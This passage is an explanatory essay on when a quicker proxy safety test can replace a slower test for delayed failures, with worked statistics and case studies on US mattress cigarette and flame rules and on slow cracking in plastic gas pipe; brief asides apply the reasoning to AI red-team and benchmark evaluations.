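# When a cheaper proxy test can replace a test for slow or delayed failures

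## What it means for one test to stand in for another

Makers of mattresses, medicines and AI models test their products for safety before release, and these tests vary widely in length and cost. A long test usually exists because somebody worried about a hazard that shows up late, such as a cancer after years of dosing or a crack in an old pipe. Since every product already goes through a shorter test, someone eventually proposes dropping the long one. The question is then whether a product that has passed the shorter test, A, still needs the longer test, B, which is meant to detect a slower hazard.

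US rules, for example, require mattresses to resist both a lighted cigarette and an open flame. Mohorovic (2016), in *Statement Of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic*, asked whether the flame test makes the cigarette test unnecessary. He was a member of the commission that enforces both rules, and he complained that it had passed up the chance to find out.

A *delayed failure* appears only after long use, ageing, exposure or many steps. The *slow test* checks for it directly, and the *proxy test* is the quicker or cheaper test whose result would replace the slow test's. A *false pass* is a product that passes the proxy test but would fail the slow test. The *residual risk* is the probability of the delayed failure among products that pass the proxy test. Whether the proxy can replace the slow test depends on this risk, because if it is low enough, the slow test would reveal few further failures.

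### What a pass on the proxy is worth

Take 1,000 designs, of which 50 are prone to a slow failure. A proxy test catches 30 of the 50 and also wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 sound designs. On average (hence the half designs) the results come out like this:

| | Pass the proxy | Fail the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to the slow failure | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| All designs | 922.5 | 77.5 | 1,000 |

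The residual risk is 20 out of 922.5, or about 2.2%. The proxy has more than halved the risk from 5%, but 20 bad designs will still reach customers.

If the proxy instead rejects 5% of all designs, whether or not they are prone to the slow failure, it rejects 2.5 prone designs and 47.5 sound ones. Of the 950 that remain, 47.5 are prone, which is still 5%. This proxy may be an excellent test of something else, but it gives the maker no information about the slow failure.

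A proxy's usefulness depends on the gap between how often prone designs pass it and how often sound designs do. Once a design passes, the odds that it is prone equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the share of prone designs that pass and divided by the share of sound designs that pass. The useful proxy passes 40% of prone designs and 95% of sound ones, so the odds fall from 50:950 to 20:902.5. The useless proxy passes 95% of both, so the odds don't change.

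Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack works on 90% of both, a failed attempt leaves those odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence of safety despite the attack's high success rate on unsafe models.

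Residual risk also depends on the share of tested designs that are prone. Suppose a new family of designs has 200 prone members in every 1,000 instead of 50, and the proxy still catches 60% of them. Then 80 prone designs pass alongside 760 sound ones, and the residual risk is 9.5%, even though the proxy has not changed. A maker who quotes a residual risk from the last decade for current materials is assuming that the share of prone designs has stayed the same.

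When failures are rare, general agreement between two tests is close to meaningless, though people often cite this looser standard to defend a substitution. A "test" that passes every design agrees with the slow test on 950 of the 1,000 designs above. The useful proxy agrees on only 932.5, so a ranking by agreement would put it below the test that passes everything.

Even a high correlation between proxy scores and slow results doesn't give the residual risk. If every unit of an old design lasts as many years as its proxy score, and every unit of a new design lasts half as many, the correlation within each design is perfect. But if the new design scores 12 and the old one scores 10, the new design looks better even though it wears out after 6 years instead of 10. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) discusses the medical version of this problem, in which researchers expect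 a better early measurement in the treated group to imply a better outcome because the two correlate.

### Three grounds for a substitution

Dropping the slow test removes the direct check, so there must be another reason to believe the residual risk is low.

One possible reason a proxy can stand in for a slower test is that it speeds up the process that produces the failure. Engineers call this an accelerated test, and they call the process (physical, biological or behavioral) the failure mechanism. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, 14 times the normal rate, the median life falls to roughly 10 months. The engineer multiplies the test life by 14 to estimate the life in ordinary use. This works if the bearing wears out after the same number of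 loads at either rate.

Heat and voltage need a more elaborate conversion, using a formula for how the mechanism responds, and the result can depend heavily on that formula. In a spring fatigue test that Escobar and Meeker describe, changing one assumption about the shape of the curve cut the estimated life by which 10% of springs would fail from 900 million cycles to 84 million. The test data could not firmly rule out either shape. Escobar and Meeker also cite another engineer, Evans, who warned that speeding a test up tenfold is reasonable but that much larger factors tend to be "figments of the imagination".

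An accelerated test cannot replace the slow test if the harsh conditions cause a different failure, or if they speed up the original failure by a different factor than the conversion assumes. Both problems can be hard to notice. In a study of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. The engineers at first included those readings, and they noticed the error because the predicted life at ordinary conditions was physically impossible. They might have missed it if the prediction had been more plausible.

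A proxy can also replace the original test when it checks for a step that must happen before the failure can. If a circuit corrodes only when moisture reaches it, a quick leak test on the housing can replace months in a humid chamber. Precursor tests in AI evaluation work the same way, by looking for a component ability that evaluators expect to appear before the dangerous one. The substitution is unsound if the failure can happen without the step being checked, as when moisture was sealed into the housing at the factory.

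Relying on a clean result from a precursor test also requires that the test would have detected the step if it were present. Kaur proposes checking this with a positive control, which means running the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability and reporting how often the procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish that rate. Without it, nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

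The last ground for relying on a proxy is a record of many past products that went through both tests. That record allows a back-test, which means checking whether the proxy would have predicted the slow-test results already in hand. The record has to include products that passed the proxy and still went through the slow test, because some of them may be false passes, which fail the slow test. A maker who ran the slow test only on suspicious products can't count these.

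If the decision is about a change, such as a new drug or a new version of a product, there should also be trial-level evidence, meaning evidence that earlier changes which improved the proxy also improved the real outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical researchers, treats a correlation between the speed of the pulse wave in the arteries and later heart disease as insufficient justification for using an early measurement. It contrasts this with pooled randomised trials showing that the effect of treatment on blood pressure goes along with its effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

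A proxy's track record stops supporting the substitution when new products differ from the old ones in ways that affect the failure, or when designers have learned to pass the proxy without fixing the problem it used to indicate. The substitution itself tends to cause the second problem, because designers focus on the proxy once it is the only test they have to pass.

### What a run without failures shows

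Many records, particularly short ones, contain no failures, but they still limit how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting zero complications, and advised using it for *n* above 30.

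In a back-test, if 100 products pass the proxy and all also pass the slow test, the upper bound on the residual risk is 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 such products, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. By Kaur's calculation, a model that produces nothing harmful on a benchmark of 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of 0.57%, about one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would still produce nothing harmful on the benchmark 59% of the time. These figures overstate how much the benchmark can show, because benchmark authors usually write many prompts from one template, so the trials are not independent. With families of ten prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, a standard rough correction divides the 520 prompts by 1.9, leaving the equivalent of about 270 independent ones.

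The larger limitation is that a trial covers only the period it ran for. If a failure cannot begin before month 13, no number of twelve-month trials will detect it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, therefore recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how many patients the researchers studied "and for how long".

Drug regulators' rules account for this limit. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use in non-life-threatening conditions. It calls for 300 to 600 patients treated for six months, on the grounds that most side effects first appear within the first few months. Some serious ones may appear only later, so it also calls for 100 patients treated for at least a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the one-year incidence is probably no higher than 3%,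 by the rule of three. These patients provide no direct evidence about harms that first appear in the fifth year of treatment. The guideline calls for a larger or longer study when animal data, related drugs or the drug's own pharmacology suggest a late harm.

Kaur states that a clean result puts no limit on harm under conditions the test did not sample, unless a further assumption links those conditions to the ones it did. For a delayed failure, that assumption has to come from one of the three grounds, and cannot be obtained by increasing *n*.

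### Clearing a product and selecting products to test

A proxy can be good enough for one use but not for another. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, lists several uses for an early biological measurement, including deciding whether a candidate drug goes on to the next stage and replacing the clinical outcome when researchers compare the new drug with standard treatment. When the measurement is used to select candidates, a false pass wastes some money, but the later trial catches it. When it replaces the clinical outcome, the drug is cleared on the basis of the measurement, and no later trial follows to catch a mistake.

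In the worked example, the proxy is a very good guide to which designs need a slow test. Of the 77.5 designs that fail the proxy, 30 are prone, or 39%. A maker who can run only 78 slow tests and uses them on these designs will find about 30 of the 50 prone designs. Finding as many by picking designs at random would take about 600 slow tests. But if the maker then sells the other 922 designs without a slow test, it is using the proxy to clear them, even if it calls the proxy only a guide, and the 20 false passes will be among the designs it sells.

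Some tests are suited only to finding weak points in a design. In one family that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers shake a product and cycle its temperature well beyond anything it will meet in use. When something breaks, the engineers work out why and whether it could happen in the field. Escobar and Meeker call it very risky to predict from these results how a product will perform in ordinary use, because the makers use the results to change the product and nobody knows how to translate results under the test stress to normal use.

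### The costs on each side

There are usually good reasons to want to drop a slow test. Slow tests take time and money, and in toxicology they also use animals. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* lists smaller size, shorter duration and lower cost as advantages of drug trials that use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about. Sometimes a full-length test is impossible. Escobar and Meeker mention satellite builders who may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 or 15 years.

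The missed failures count against this, and they mostly affect people who had no say in the testing. Kaur's rule for weighing the two is to release the product when the odds that it is unsafe are lower than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from releasing an unsafe product. In the worked example, the odds were 1 to 19 before the proxy test and are about 1 to 45 after a pass. Dropping the slow test therefore makes sense if the loss from a missed failure is less than about 45 times the loss from needlessly holding back a sound design. This might be true if the failure is a squeaky hinge. If the loss from a missed failure is a thousand times as large, the remaining risk has to be near 0.1%. To show that, a back-test would need about 3,000 products that passed the proxy, none of which failed the slow test.

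## Mattress fires: the open-flame test and the smoldering-cigarette test

A new mattress design must meet two federal fire rules before it can be sold in the United States. The older one, 16 CFR 1632, has been in force since June 1973 and tests with lighted cigarettes. The newer one, 16 CFR 1633, took effect in July 2007 and tests with gas burners. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces both. In 2005, before the newer rule was final, commenters argued that it would make the older one unnecessary, and more than twenty years later the Commission still hasn't decided whether it does.

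The open-flame test is the proxy, and the cigarette test is the slow test that people propose to drop. It counts as slow because the fire it tests for can smolder through padding for hours before anyone sees a flame, though the test itself doesn't take especially long to run.

### How each test works

CPSC staff's *Draft Proposed Technical Amendment to 16 CFR Part 1632* (2010) describes the cigarette procedure. The tester covers half of the sleeping surface with two layers of sheeting and leaves the other half bare, then places nine lighted cigarettes on the bare half and nine between the sheets. On a plain mattress, four of each nine go on the smooth surface and five along the tape edge, the stitched border where the top meets the side. If the surface also has quilting or tufts, three cigarettes go on each kind of feature. The tester lets the cigarettes burn to the end and replaces any that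 go out early. The design fails if the char at any location grows longer than two inches.

The test deliberately uses a cigarette that is a strong ignition source. The original specification described an unfiltered Pall Mall, which government researchers had identified as the most severe smoldering source.

The cigarette rule requires testing six surfaces, which takes 108 cigarettes. Since March 2006 the Commission has accepted two surfaces, or 36 cigarettes, for new designs made to comply with the flame rule. By the rule of three, 108 cigarettes without a failure would put the chance that any one of them starts a spreading char at no more than about 3%. With 36 cigarettes the limit is about 8%, and the true limit is higher because cigarettes on the same mattress are not independent trials. The International Sleep Products Association (ISPA), the mattress makers' trade body, wants the Commission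 to make the reduction permanent. ISPA (2024) told the Commission that, in practice, the reduction had lowered costs and had not affected safety.

In the flame test described in CPSC's *Final Rule* (2006), the laboratory sets up a full-scale mattress, usually a twin, with its foundation if the maker sells the two as a set. Two T-shaped propane burners imitate burning bedclothes, one applied to the top for 70 seconds and the other to the side for 50. The mattress then burns freely, and the laboratory measures the heat it gives off throughout the 30-minute test. The mattress passes if its rate of heat release never exceeds 200 kilowatts and the total for the first ten minutes is no more than 15 megajoules, an average of 25 kilowatts. The maker must test at least three specimens of each design, and all must pass.

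A fire of about 1,000 kilowatts will bring a typical room to flashover, the point at which everything in it ignites at once. Traditional twin mattresses, all of which met the cigarette rule, peaked above 2,000 kilowatts in less than five minutes. So the cigarette test can't replace the flame test. These results don't show whether the flame test could replace the cigarette test.

The open-flame test is a cheap proxy only because the law already requires it. Burning three mattresses is not cheap, since the average factory price of a mattress and foundation was $272 in 2004. But a maker who must run the test anyway pays nothing extra to use the result as a proxy.

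Dropping the cigarette test would also save fairly little. The staff's 2010 figures imply a cost of about $630 for each new design, and the staff estimated that testing and certification cost the whole industry roughly $700,000 a year. The industry shipped about 23 million mattresses a year in the mid-2000s, so this comes to around three cents per mattress, excluding whatever makers spend on materials to pass the test.

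### Why a flame barrier may not stop a smolder

In a flame, heat drives gases out of a material and the gases burn in the air around it. In smoldering, oxygen reacts directly with the hot solid, without a flame. The reaction can sustain itself if the material leaves a porous char that lets air in and holds the heat. Cotton and rayon, both cellulose, smolder readily. A cigarette on a thick layer of untreated cotton can start a patch of char that spreads inward for hours, giving off carbon monoxide. It may burst into flame much later, if it gets hotter or reaches more air, and by then the fumes may already have killed the person in the bed.

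Polyester and nylon tend to melt and shrink away from a cigarette, which leaves little to smolder, but they burn readily once a flame has taken hold. A single scale of fire resistance, with cigarettes near the bottom and propane burners near the top, therefore doesn't describe these materials well.

Makers can pass the flame test by putting a barrier of flame-resistant fabric or batting beneath the ticking (the outer cover fabric). Whether the barrier also resists smoldering depends on what it is made of and what lies above it. Cotton batting treated with boric acid probably helps against both kinds of fire. ISPA complains that even small amounts of boric acid in commercial batting can spoil the results of a cigarette test that uses batting as its base.

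A cigarette rests on top of the ticking, so a thick cotton cover can smolder without involving the barrier underneath. A barrier that blocks flames for half an hour might also let through enough heat to ignite the padding if the cover smolders against it for three hours.

The flame test would miss much of this even if its burners started a smolder. A small patch of smoldering cotton releases heat far too slowly to reach 200 kilowatts, or to average 25 kilowatts over ten minutes, and the flame rule doesn't limit char length.

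The flame test gives makers some reason to keep large amounts of untreated cotton, which is prone to smoldering, away from the surface. A kilogram of cotton gives off very roughly 16 megajoules when it burns completely, so a mattress that burned off a kilogram of loose cotton in the first ten minutes would exceed the limit. But a cover that weighs less than a kilogram can still smolder, and dense cotton may not burn off that fast.

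When Commission staff tested upholstered furniture, a barrier that had qualified on small samples did not consistently prevent smoldering in full-size chairs. This is only indirect evidence about mattresses, because chairs have deep crevices that trap heat and the staff compared small samples with whole chairs, not a flame test with a cigarette test. Still, it suggests that adding a barrier is not always enough to stop smoldering. The Commission had a similar concern about flames when it wrote the mattress rule, so it required burning whole mattresses because their construction is too complicated to judge from the parts.

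The rules on changing materials make the problem worse. Under the flame rule, a maker who has qualified one design can usually switch to a different ticking without burning another mattress, unless the original ticking was there to improve the test result. Suppose a maker qualifies a design with a polyester cover and then sells it with a heavy cotton one. The cigarette rule currently requires the maker to show that the new fabric is acceptable. Without that rule, the maker could switch to cotton without testing the new version.

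A fabric change that makes no difference under one rule can matter a great deal under the other. ISPA understands that the Commission has met cases in which a maker properly replaced one ticking with another of the same class under the cigarette rule, and the mattress then failed the flame test. In these cases the cigarette rule's fabric classes missed a flame problem. The concern for repeal is the opposite, that the flame test would miss a smoldering problem.

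### The 2005 notice and its fire figures

The Commission proposed the flame rule in January 2005. Several commenters replied that running both tests would be burdensome and that the cigarette test would no longer be needed. That June, the Commission responded in the Federal Register with an *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2005), which announced that it might revoke or amend the cigarette rule.

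Both rules were later in force under the Flammable Fabrics Act, which sets out how to adopt a standard but doesn't explicitly cover revoking one. To adopt a standard, the Commission must find that the public needs it for protection against an unreasonable risk of fire. The Commission reasoned that revoking one should require the reverse finding, that dropping the standard would not result in an unreasonable risk. The remaining risk must therefore be low, though not necessarily zero, and nobody defined "unreasonable" numerically.

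In the notice, the Commission asked for information on five subjects. The most important was how likely a mattress that met the flame standard was to "automatically conform" to the cigarette standard without further treatment or modification, and the technical basis for that estimate. In the previous section's worked example, this likelihood is the share of designs passing the proxy that would also pass the slow test.

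It also asked how to identify smolder-prone materials, and what conditions smoldering could produce in a room if the mattress met the flame standard. Its example was a mattress with a very heavy cellulose cover or a layer of untreated cotton batting, so it had evidently considered how a mattress might pass one test and fail the other. It also asked about mattress pads, which the proposed flame standard did not cover, so dropping the cigarette rule would leave them subject to neither test. Finally, it asked about costs, especially for small firms.

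According to the notice, mattresses or bedding were the first thing to ignite in about 19,400 home fires that fire departments attended each year from 1995 to 1999. These fires killed 440 people a year. Open flames started 35% of the fires, and smoking materials started 30%.

The Commission cautioned that its own figures were "not necessarily an accurate indication" of the risk without the cigarette test, because makers had been required to pass it since 1973. A low number of cigarette fires could mean that the hazard had disappeared or that the test was preventing it. Field data are easier to use when the slow test was never in force, as when US road-safety regulators declined to require a tire-ageing test.

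Later figures have the same problem, but they do show how serious the remaining fires were. These are the staff's annual averages for 2005 to 2007, with the last column worked out from the first two:

| What started the fire | Fires a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking materials | 2,100 | 170 | 8.1 |
| Open flame | 2,400 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Other | 5,400 | 150 | 2.8 |
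| All | 9,900 | 370 | 3.7 |

Fires started by smoking materials were about four times as likely to kill someone as open-flame fires. The staff counted mattress and bedding fires together because it is hard to tell afterwards which ignited first. Some of the 170 deaths may therefore have come from fires that started in a blanket, and neither test would have prevented those ignitions. Most of the period was also before the open-flame rule took effect.

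The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory whose research produced the flame test, credits the newer mattress laws with reducing deaths from bed fires, which have fallen by two-thirds since those laws passed, according to its *Eliminating deaths from flaming bed fires (2000s)*. But the cigarette rule remained in force the whole time and Americans were smoking less, so we can't tell from the decline what would have happened with the flame rule alone.

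### Two decades without an answer

After the 2005 notice, ISPA's safety division began a project at NIST to develop a small-scale smoldering test and to determine whether the cigarette rule was still needed once the flame rule was in force. At the Commission's request, Ohlemiller (2008) also examined how testers decide whether a mattress is smoldering, in *On the Criteria for Smoldering Ignition*. ISPA ended the project in 2009, with the research incomplete, because of problems controlling the standard test materials. The Commission received no data from the project.

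Meanwhile, in January 2008, R.J. Reynolds told the Commission's staff that it would stop making the cigarette used in the smoldering test, the conventional unfiltered Pall Mall, in February. Industry groups suggested replacing it with a weaker ignition source, such as the reduced-ignition cigarettes that states had begun to require, which are more likely to go out when left unattended. The staff refused because they thought a weaker cigarette might let makers return to materials that smolder more easily. They wanted the change to be "safety-neutral", so NIST developed a standard cigarette about as strong as the old Pall Mall.

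The Commission adopted it by five votes to none in CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Mattresses and Mattress Pads; Technical Amendment* (2011). CPSC (2021) updated the standard cigarette again. Both times, the Commission kept the cigarette test working but left open whether the test was needed.

During the ten-year review of the flame rule, which ended in 2016, ISPA and its safety division asked the Commission to rescind the cigarette rule as redundant or, failing that, to consider merging the two, according to the trade magazine BedTimes. The staff replied that the rules had different scopes and covered different hazards. They deferred the comments until the next step on the 2005 notice.

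Mohorovic objected that the schedule included no such step and that nobody had worked on the notice for several years. He did not claim to know whether a mattress that could withstand an open flame would necessarily withstand a smoldering cigarette. He wrote that many people believed it would, and he found some intuitive logic in that. Others pointed to the different heat dynamics of a long smolder and a brief, intense flame.

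He also pointed to the flame rule's own record. The staff had expected it to cut the relevant deaths by about 73.5% once every mattress complied, but the review suggested it might be only about 60% as effective, a reduction of around 44%. The staff could not explain the gap. They had assumed that Americans replace their mattresses within 10 years and now thought 14 was closer, so the rule may have needed more time. Still, it's awkward to rely more on the flame test as a proxy just after it has fallen short of its original purpose for reasons nobody has worked out.

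In 2017 the Commission asked the industry what materials and methods it used to comply with both rules. The six comments it received gave it only a limited understanding of industry practice. It tried again with a public meeting, announced in the Federal Register's *Standard for the Flammability of Mattresses and Mattress Pads* (2023), and invited comments on possible revocation or amendment. One of the topics was "prototype data trends related to compliance with both standards", roughly the information the Commission had wanted in 2005.

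By this time the discussion had moved toward reorganizing the rules. ISPA's *CPSC Announces Meeting and Requests Comments on Mattress Flammability Standards* (2023) describes a possible change that would move all the mattress requirements into the flame rule and leave the old smoldering rule to cover pads. ISPA asked for this in its 2024 comments. Makers would still have to meet a smoldering requirement, so the proposal is much milder than repeal, but the requirement would have a different part number and makers would have more freedom to rely on earlier tests when they change materials. ISPA's *CPSC Convenes Public Meeting on Mattress Flammability Standards* reports that in November 2024 the Commission discussed organizing the rules by product instead of by hazard, and that ISPA expected another meeting in 2025.

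Both rules are still in force. On June 18, 2026, the Commission proposed renewing the record-keeping and labeling requirements for both, according to ISPA's *CPSC Publishes Information Request For Mattress Flammability Standards* (2026). A later renewal notice for both rules takes comments until November 27, 2026, according to PRIA's *Mattress Flammability Reporting Rules Up for Renewal* (2026), a page on a website that summarizes federal notices. These renewals deal with paperwork and don't show that the Commission has reconsidered whether the cigarette rule is needed.

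### Repeal or keep

The best argument for repeal is probably that mattress materials have changed. According to ISPA, most mattresses before the cigarette rule contained large amounts of cotton or similar fibers in the cover and padding. Makers have since removed most of these fibers. Covers now often contain much polyester or nylon, the padding is often polyurethane foam, and ISPA reports that these materials did not ignite when exposed to a smoldering source. If few designs are prone to smolder, the remaining risk after a flame test is low even if the test adds no information about smoldering.

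Fewer cigarettes also reach mattresses now. ISPA cites a fall in smoking among US adults from 40% in 1974 to 11% in 2024, and all fifty states require reduced-ignition cigarettes. Smoke alarms were in 22% of homes in 1979 and 96% in 2009. These changes reduce the number of people a false pass could kill, although they don't make mattresses more resistant.

The Commission's own estimates also lend some support to repeal. When it adopted the flame rule, it counted 330 deaths a year in fires that the rule could affect, including 180 in smoking fires. It expected the rule to prevent 240 to 270 deaths a year. Since only 150 deaths were in other fires, at least 90 of the prevented deaths would have to be in smoking fires. A fire that starts with a cigarette often grows into a blaze, and a mattress that burns slowly gives people time to escape. The flame rule can therefore prevent deaths from cigarette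 fires even if it doesn't prevent cigarettes from igniting mattresses.

That argument holds for people killed by the blaze, but it is much weaker for someone asleep next to a smoldering mattress, who may die from the fumes before there is any flame for the barrier to block.

The argument from materials also has a weakness, because the materials changed while the cigarette rule was in force. If makers gave up cotton partly to pass the test, repeal would remove that reason, and a company that wanted to advertise a natural-fiber mattress could bring cotton back. The staff made this point in 2010, writing that future mattresses should not become easier to ignite than those of the previous three decades. In the terms of the worked example, the slow test may be part of the reason the share of prone designs is low today.

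Reduced-ignition cigarettes are also a weaker safeguard than their name suggests. The model state law allows up to 25% of the cigarettes in a test to burn their full length, and in 2010 the staff found that only eight states required audits to check compliance. The staff knew of no studies at that time showing how much these cigarettes had reduced fires in beds and furniture.

ISPA adds that an open flame is "far more challenging" than a cigarette. The flame does produce more heat, but a char that spreads over several hours depends more on air and insulation than on the strength of whatever lit it. Passing the open-flame test therefore doesn't by itself show that a mattress will resist smoldering.

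The financial case for repeal is also weak. If dropping the test raised deaths from smoking-related bed fires by 1%, the 2005–2007 figures imply nearly two more deaths a year, for a saving of about $700,000 in testing. The number of deaths is presumably lower now because fewer people smoke, and the true increase might be zero. But repeal would seem worthwhile only if the increase were very small.

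ISPA made a more promising suggestion in its 2024 comments. It asked the Commission to study a "safe harbor" that would exempt cover fabrics made largely of polyester, nylon and similar fibers from the burn test when a maker changes the ticking. It says these fabrics consistently do well under the current cigarette test for tickings. This would make fiber content the proxy instead of the flame test. Fiber content is much more closely tied to the failure mechanism, since a smolder is unlikely to start in a cover that melts instead of charring, and reading a fabric specification is also cheaper than running a burn test.

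The Commission would still have to decide how much cotton a blend can contain. ISPA also didn't say how many such fabrics had been tested or how many had failed, so the failure rate behind "consistently" is still unknown.

### The missing comparison

The direct way to settle the argument is to count the mattresses that passed the flame test but failed the cigarette test. No such results appear to be public. The Commission said in its 2023 notice that its staff had tested full-scale mattress prototypes since 2005, but it gave no results there.

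Enforcement records are not much help. ISPA's *CPSC Finds Substantial Number of Mattresses Tested Fail Parts 1632 and 1633* reports a sharp rise in mattresses failing each test, based on the Commission's list of violations. This suggests that modern mattresses can still fail the cigarette test, but we can't tell from it whether the ones that failed had passed the flame test or came from makers who ignored both rules. ISPA (2025) also cites tests by the bedding supplier Leggett & Platt in which many imported mattresses sold online failed the federal standards, but it doesn't separate the two standards.

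Most of the data for a back-test probably already exist in makers' files. The law requires both tests for new designs, with some exceptions for designs based on earlier ones, and makers must keep the records. According to PRIA's summary, the Commission estimates the paperwork at 33,440 hours a year, with five hours for each prototype. That implies several thousand prototypes a year, even if some count under both rules. A few years of records could supply the 3,000 or so clean results needed to show a residual risk near 0.1%. The records would have to include designs that failed during development, because a maker who found a false pass would normally fix the mattress before selling it.

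Even a clean record would not cover the mattresses the Commission needs to know about, which are the ones makers would design if a mattress had to pass only one test. Makers designed all of the mattresses in the record knowing that they had to pass both.

A laboratory experiment could help show whether the flame test can replace the cigarette test. The laboratory would build mattresses with the barriers that makers now use, add heavy cotton covers or untreated cotton padding, and run the cigarette test on the versions that still pass the flame test. At the 2010 price of about $630 a design, cigarette tests for fifty designs would cost around $32,000, plus the cost of the mattresses and the flame tests. If several smoldered, the flame test could not safely replace the cigarette test for mattresses with cotton near the surface, even if the makers' existing records looked good.

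## Plastic gas pipe: short pressure tests and slow cracking

A laboratory can run both mattress tests on a new design before anyone uses it. Gas pipe has to last for decades underground, and makers couldn't wait that long to see whether a new plastic cracked before selling it, so they had to use a proxy test. The test that American makers relied on from the 1960s to the early 1980s was poor at detecting slow cracks.

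On October 17, 1994, gas from a cracked half-inch plastic pipe exploded in Waterloo, Iowa, killing six people and injuring seven. In *Fire and Explosion, Midwest Gas Company*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, mainly blamed settling soil, which put extra stress on the pipe where it joined a steel main. The NTSB added that the plastic had poor resistance to this kind of cracking.

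The agency then looked at plastic gas pipe in general. NTSB's *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998) concluded that the American rating procedure may have overrated much of the pipe made from the 1960s through the early 1980s. The industry had installed about 215,000 miles of plastic gas pipe by 1982. Experts told the agency that slow cracking might be the second most common cause of failure in older pipe, after damage by excavators.

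### How makers rated the pipe

The Plastics Pipe Institute (PPI), the pipe makers' trade association, issued the procedure in 1963. ASTM, a standards organization, adopted it as D2837 in 1969, and makers still use it with some additions. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Obtaining Hydrostatic Design Basis for Thermoplastic Pipe Materials* (2025) calls the method "essentially an extrapolation with respect to time".

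The maker pressurizes samples of pipe at 73 °F (23 °C) and records how long each takes to break. The pressure stretches the pipe wall around its circumference. The resulting force per unit area is the hoop stress, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). At high stress, a sample may break within 10 hours. At least one sample, at a lower stress, has to last 10,000 hours, a little over a year.

The maker then plots stress against time, with both axes logarithmic, and fits a straight line. Extending the line tenfold in time, to 100,000 hours (about 11 years), gives the long-term strength. PPI put materials of similar strength into one category, so anything from 1,200 to 1,520 psi, for example, counted as 1,250 psi.

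Designers multiplied this figure by a design factor to allow for soil loads, rough handling, temperature changes and the imprecision of the procedure. The factor in the federal rules in 1998 was 0.32, so a 1,250 psi material could carry a hoop stress of 400 psi from the gas inside it.

In the early 1960s a straight line was a reasonable guess, because it fitted the laboratory results and nobody had much long-term experience with plastic pipe. The procedure's statistical checks excluded a material if its results scattered too widely or bent away from the line before 10,000 hours, but they could not detect a later bend.

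### Two ways for a pipe to break

Most plastic gas pipe is polyethylene. In laboratory pressure tests at 73 °F, the pipe usually balloons and tears, which engineers call ductile failure. Under lower stress for a longer time, a small crack may start at one point and grow slowly through the wall, leaving a narrow slit with almost no visible stretching. The procedure assumed that one line described both kinds of failure.

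Slow cracking actually follows a steeper line. In this invented example, the stress needed to burst the pipe falls by 6% with each tenfold increase in time, and the stress needed to crack it falls by 40%:

| Hours under load | Stress that bursts the pipe (psi) | Stress that cracks the pipe (psi) | Which happens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,700 | 5,000 | Bursting |
| 1,000 | 1,598 | 3,000 | Bursting |
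| 10,000 | 1,502 | 1,800 | Bursting |
| 100,000 | 1,412 | 1,080 | Cracking |
| 1,000,000 | 1,327 | 648 | Cracking |

Every sample that fails in the first 10,000 hours fails by bursting, so the results lie on a straight line that predicts a strength of 1,412 psi at 100,000 hours. The true strength at that point is 1,080 psi, because after about 25,000 hours (just under three years) the pipe fails by cracking instead, and its strength follows a different line. Testing more samples for a year would make the estimate of the bursting line more precise but would not reveal the cracking.

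An error of 332 psi makes a huge difference to the predicted life because the bursting line is so shallow. At a steady 1,000 psi, the straight line implies that the pipe will last about four million years, but slow cracking would break it in 16 years.

The burst test saves time by raising the stress, but in this example higher stress speeds up bursting far more than cracking, so the test accelerates the wrong failure mechanism.

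### Loads from outside the pipe

Gas pressure alone would rarely crack even a poor pipe. In the example, slow cracking at the permitted 400 psi would take about a thousand years. But a rock, a sharp bend or settling soil can concentrate stress at one point. The plastic can stretch slightly there and spread the load, but only while it stays ductile. Many manufacturers had assumed that it would spread the load this way, because short tests showed that it could deform a great deal before breaking.

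According to NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Brief*, the gas in the Waterloo pipe was at only 25 psi. Even if the wall had been just a tenth of the pipe's diameter thick, the hoop stress would have been about 110 psi. The pipe had been in the ground for 23 years when it cracked, just outside the fitting that joined it to the steel main.

A better extrapolation would have fixed only part of the problem, because the burst test measured resistance to internal pressure, while failures in the field frequently involved external loads and rarely came from pressure alone. According to a 1988 study for the Gas Research Institute, which sponsored research for the industry, calculating a pipe's remaining life from gas pressure alone gives unrealistically long estimates.

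### Who could have noticed

Two papers, published in 1963 and 1971, had already suggested that the line might turn downward. Minnegasco, the gas company in Minneapolis, found a practical warning sign in its own tests. It held pipe under pressure at 73 °F and 100 °F (38 °C) for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and then continued the tests until the pipe failed.

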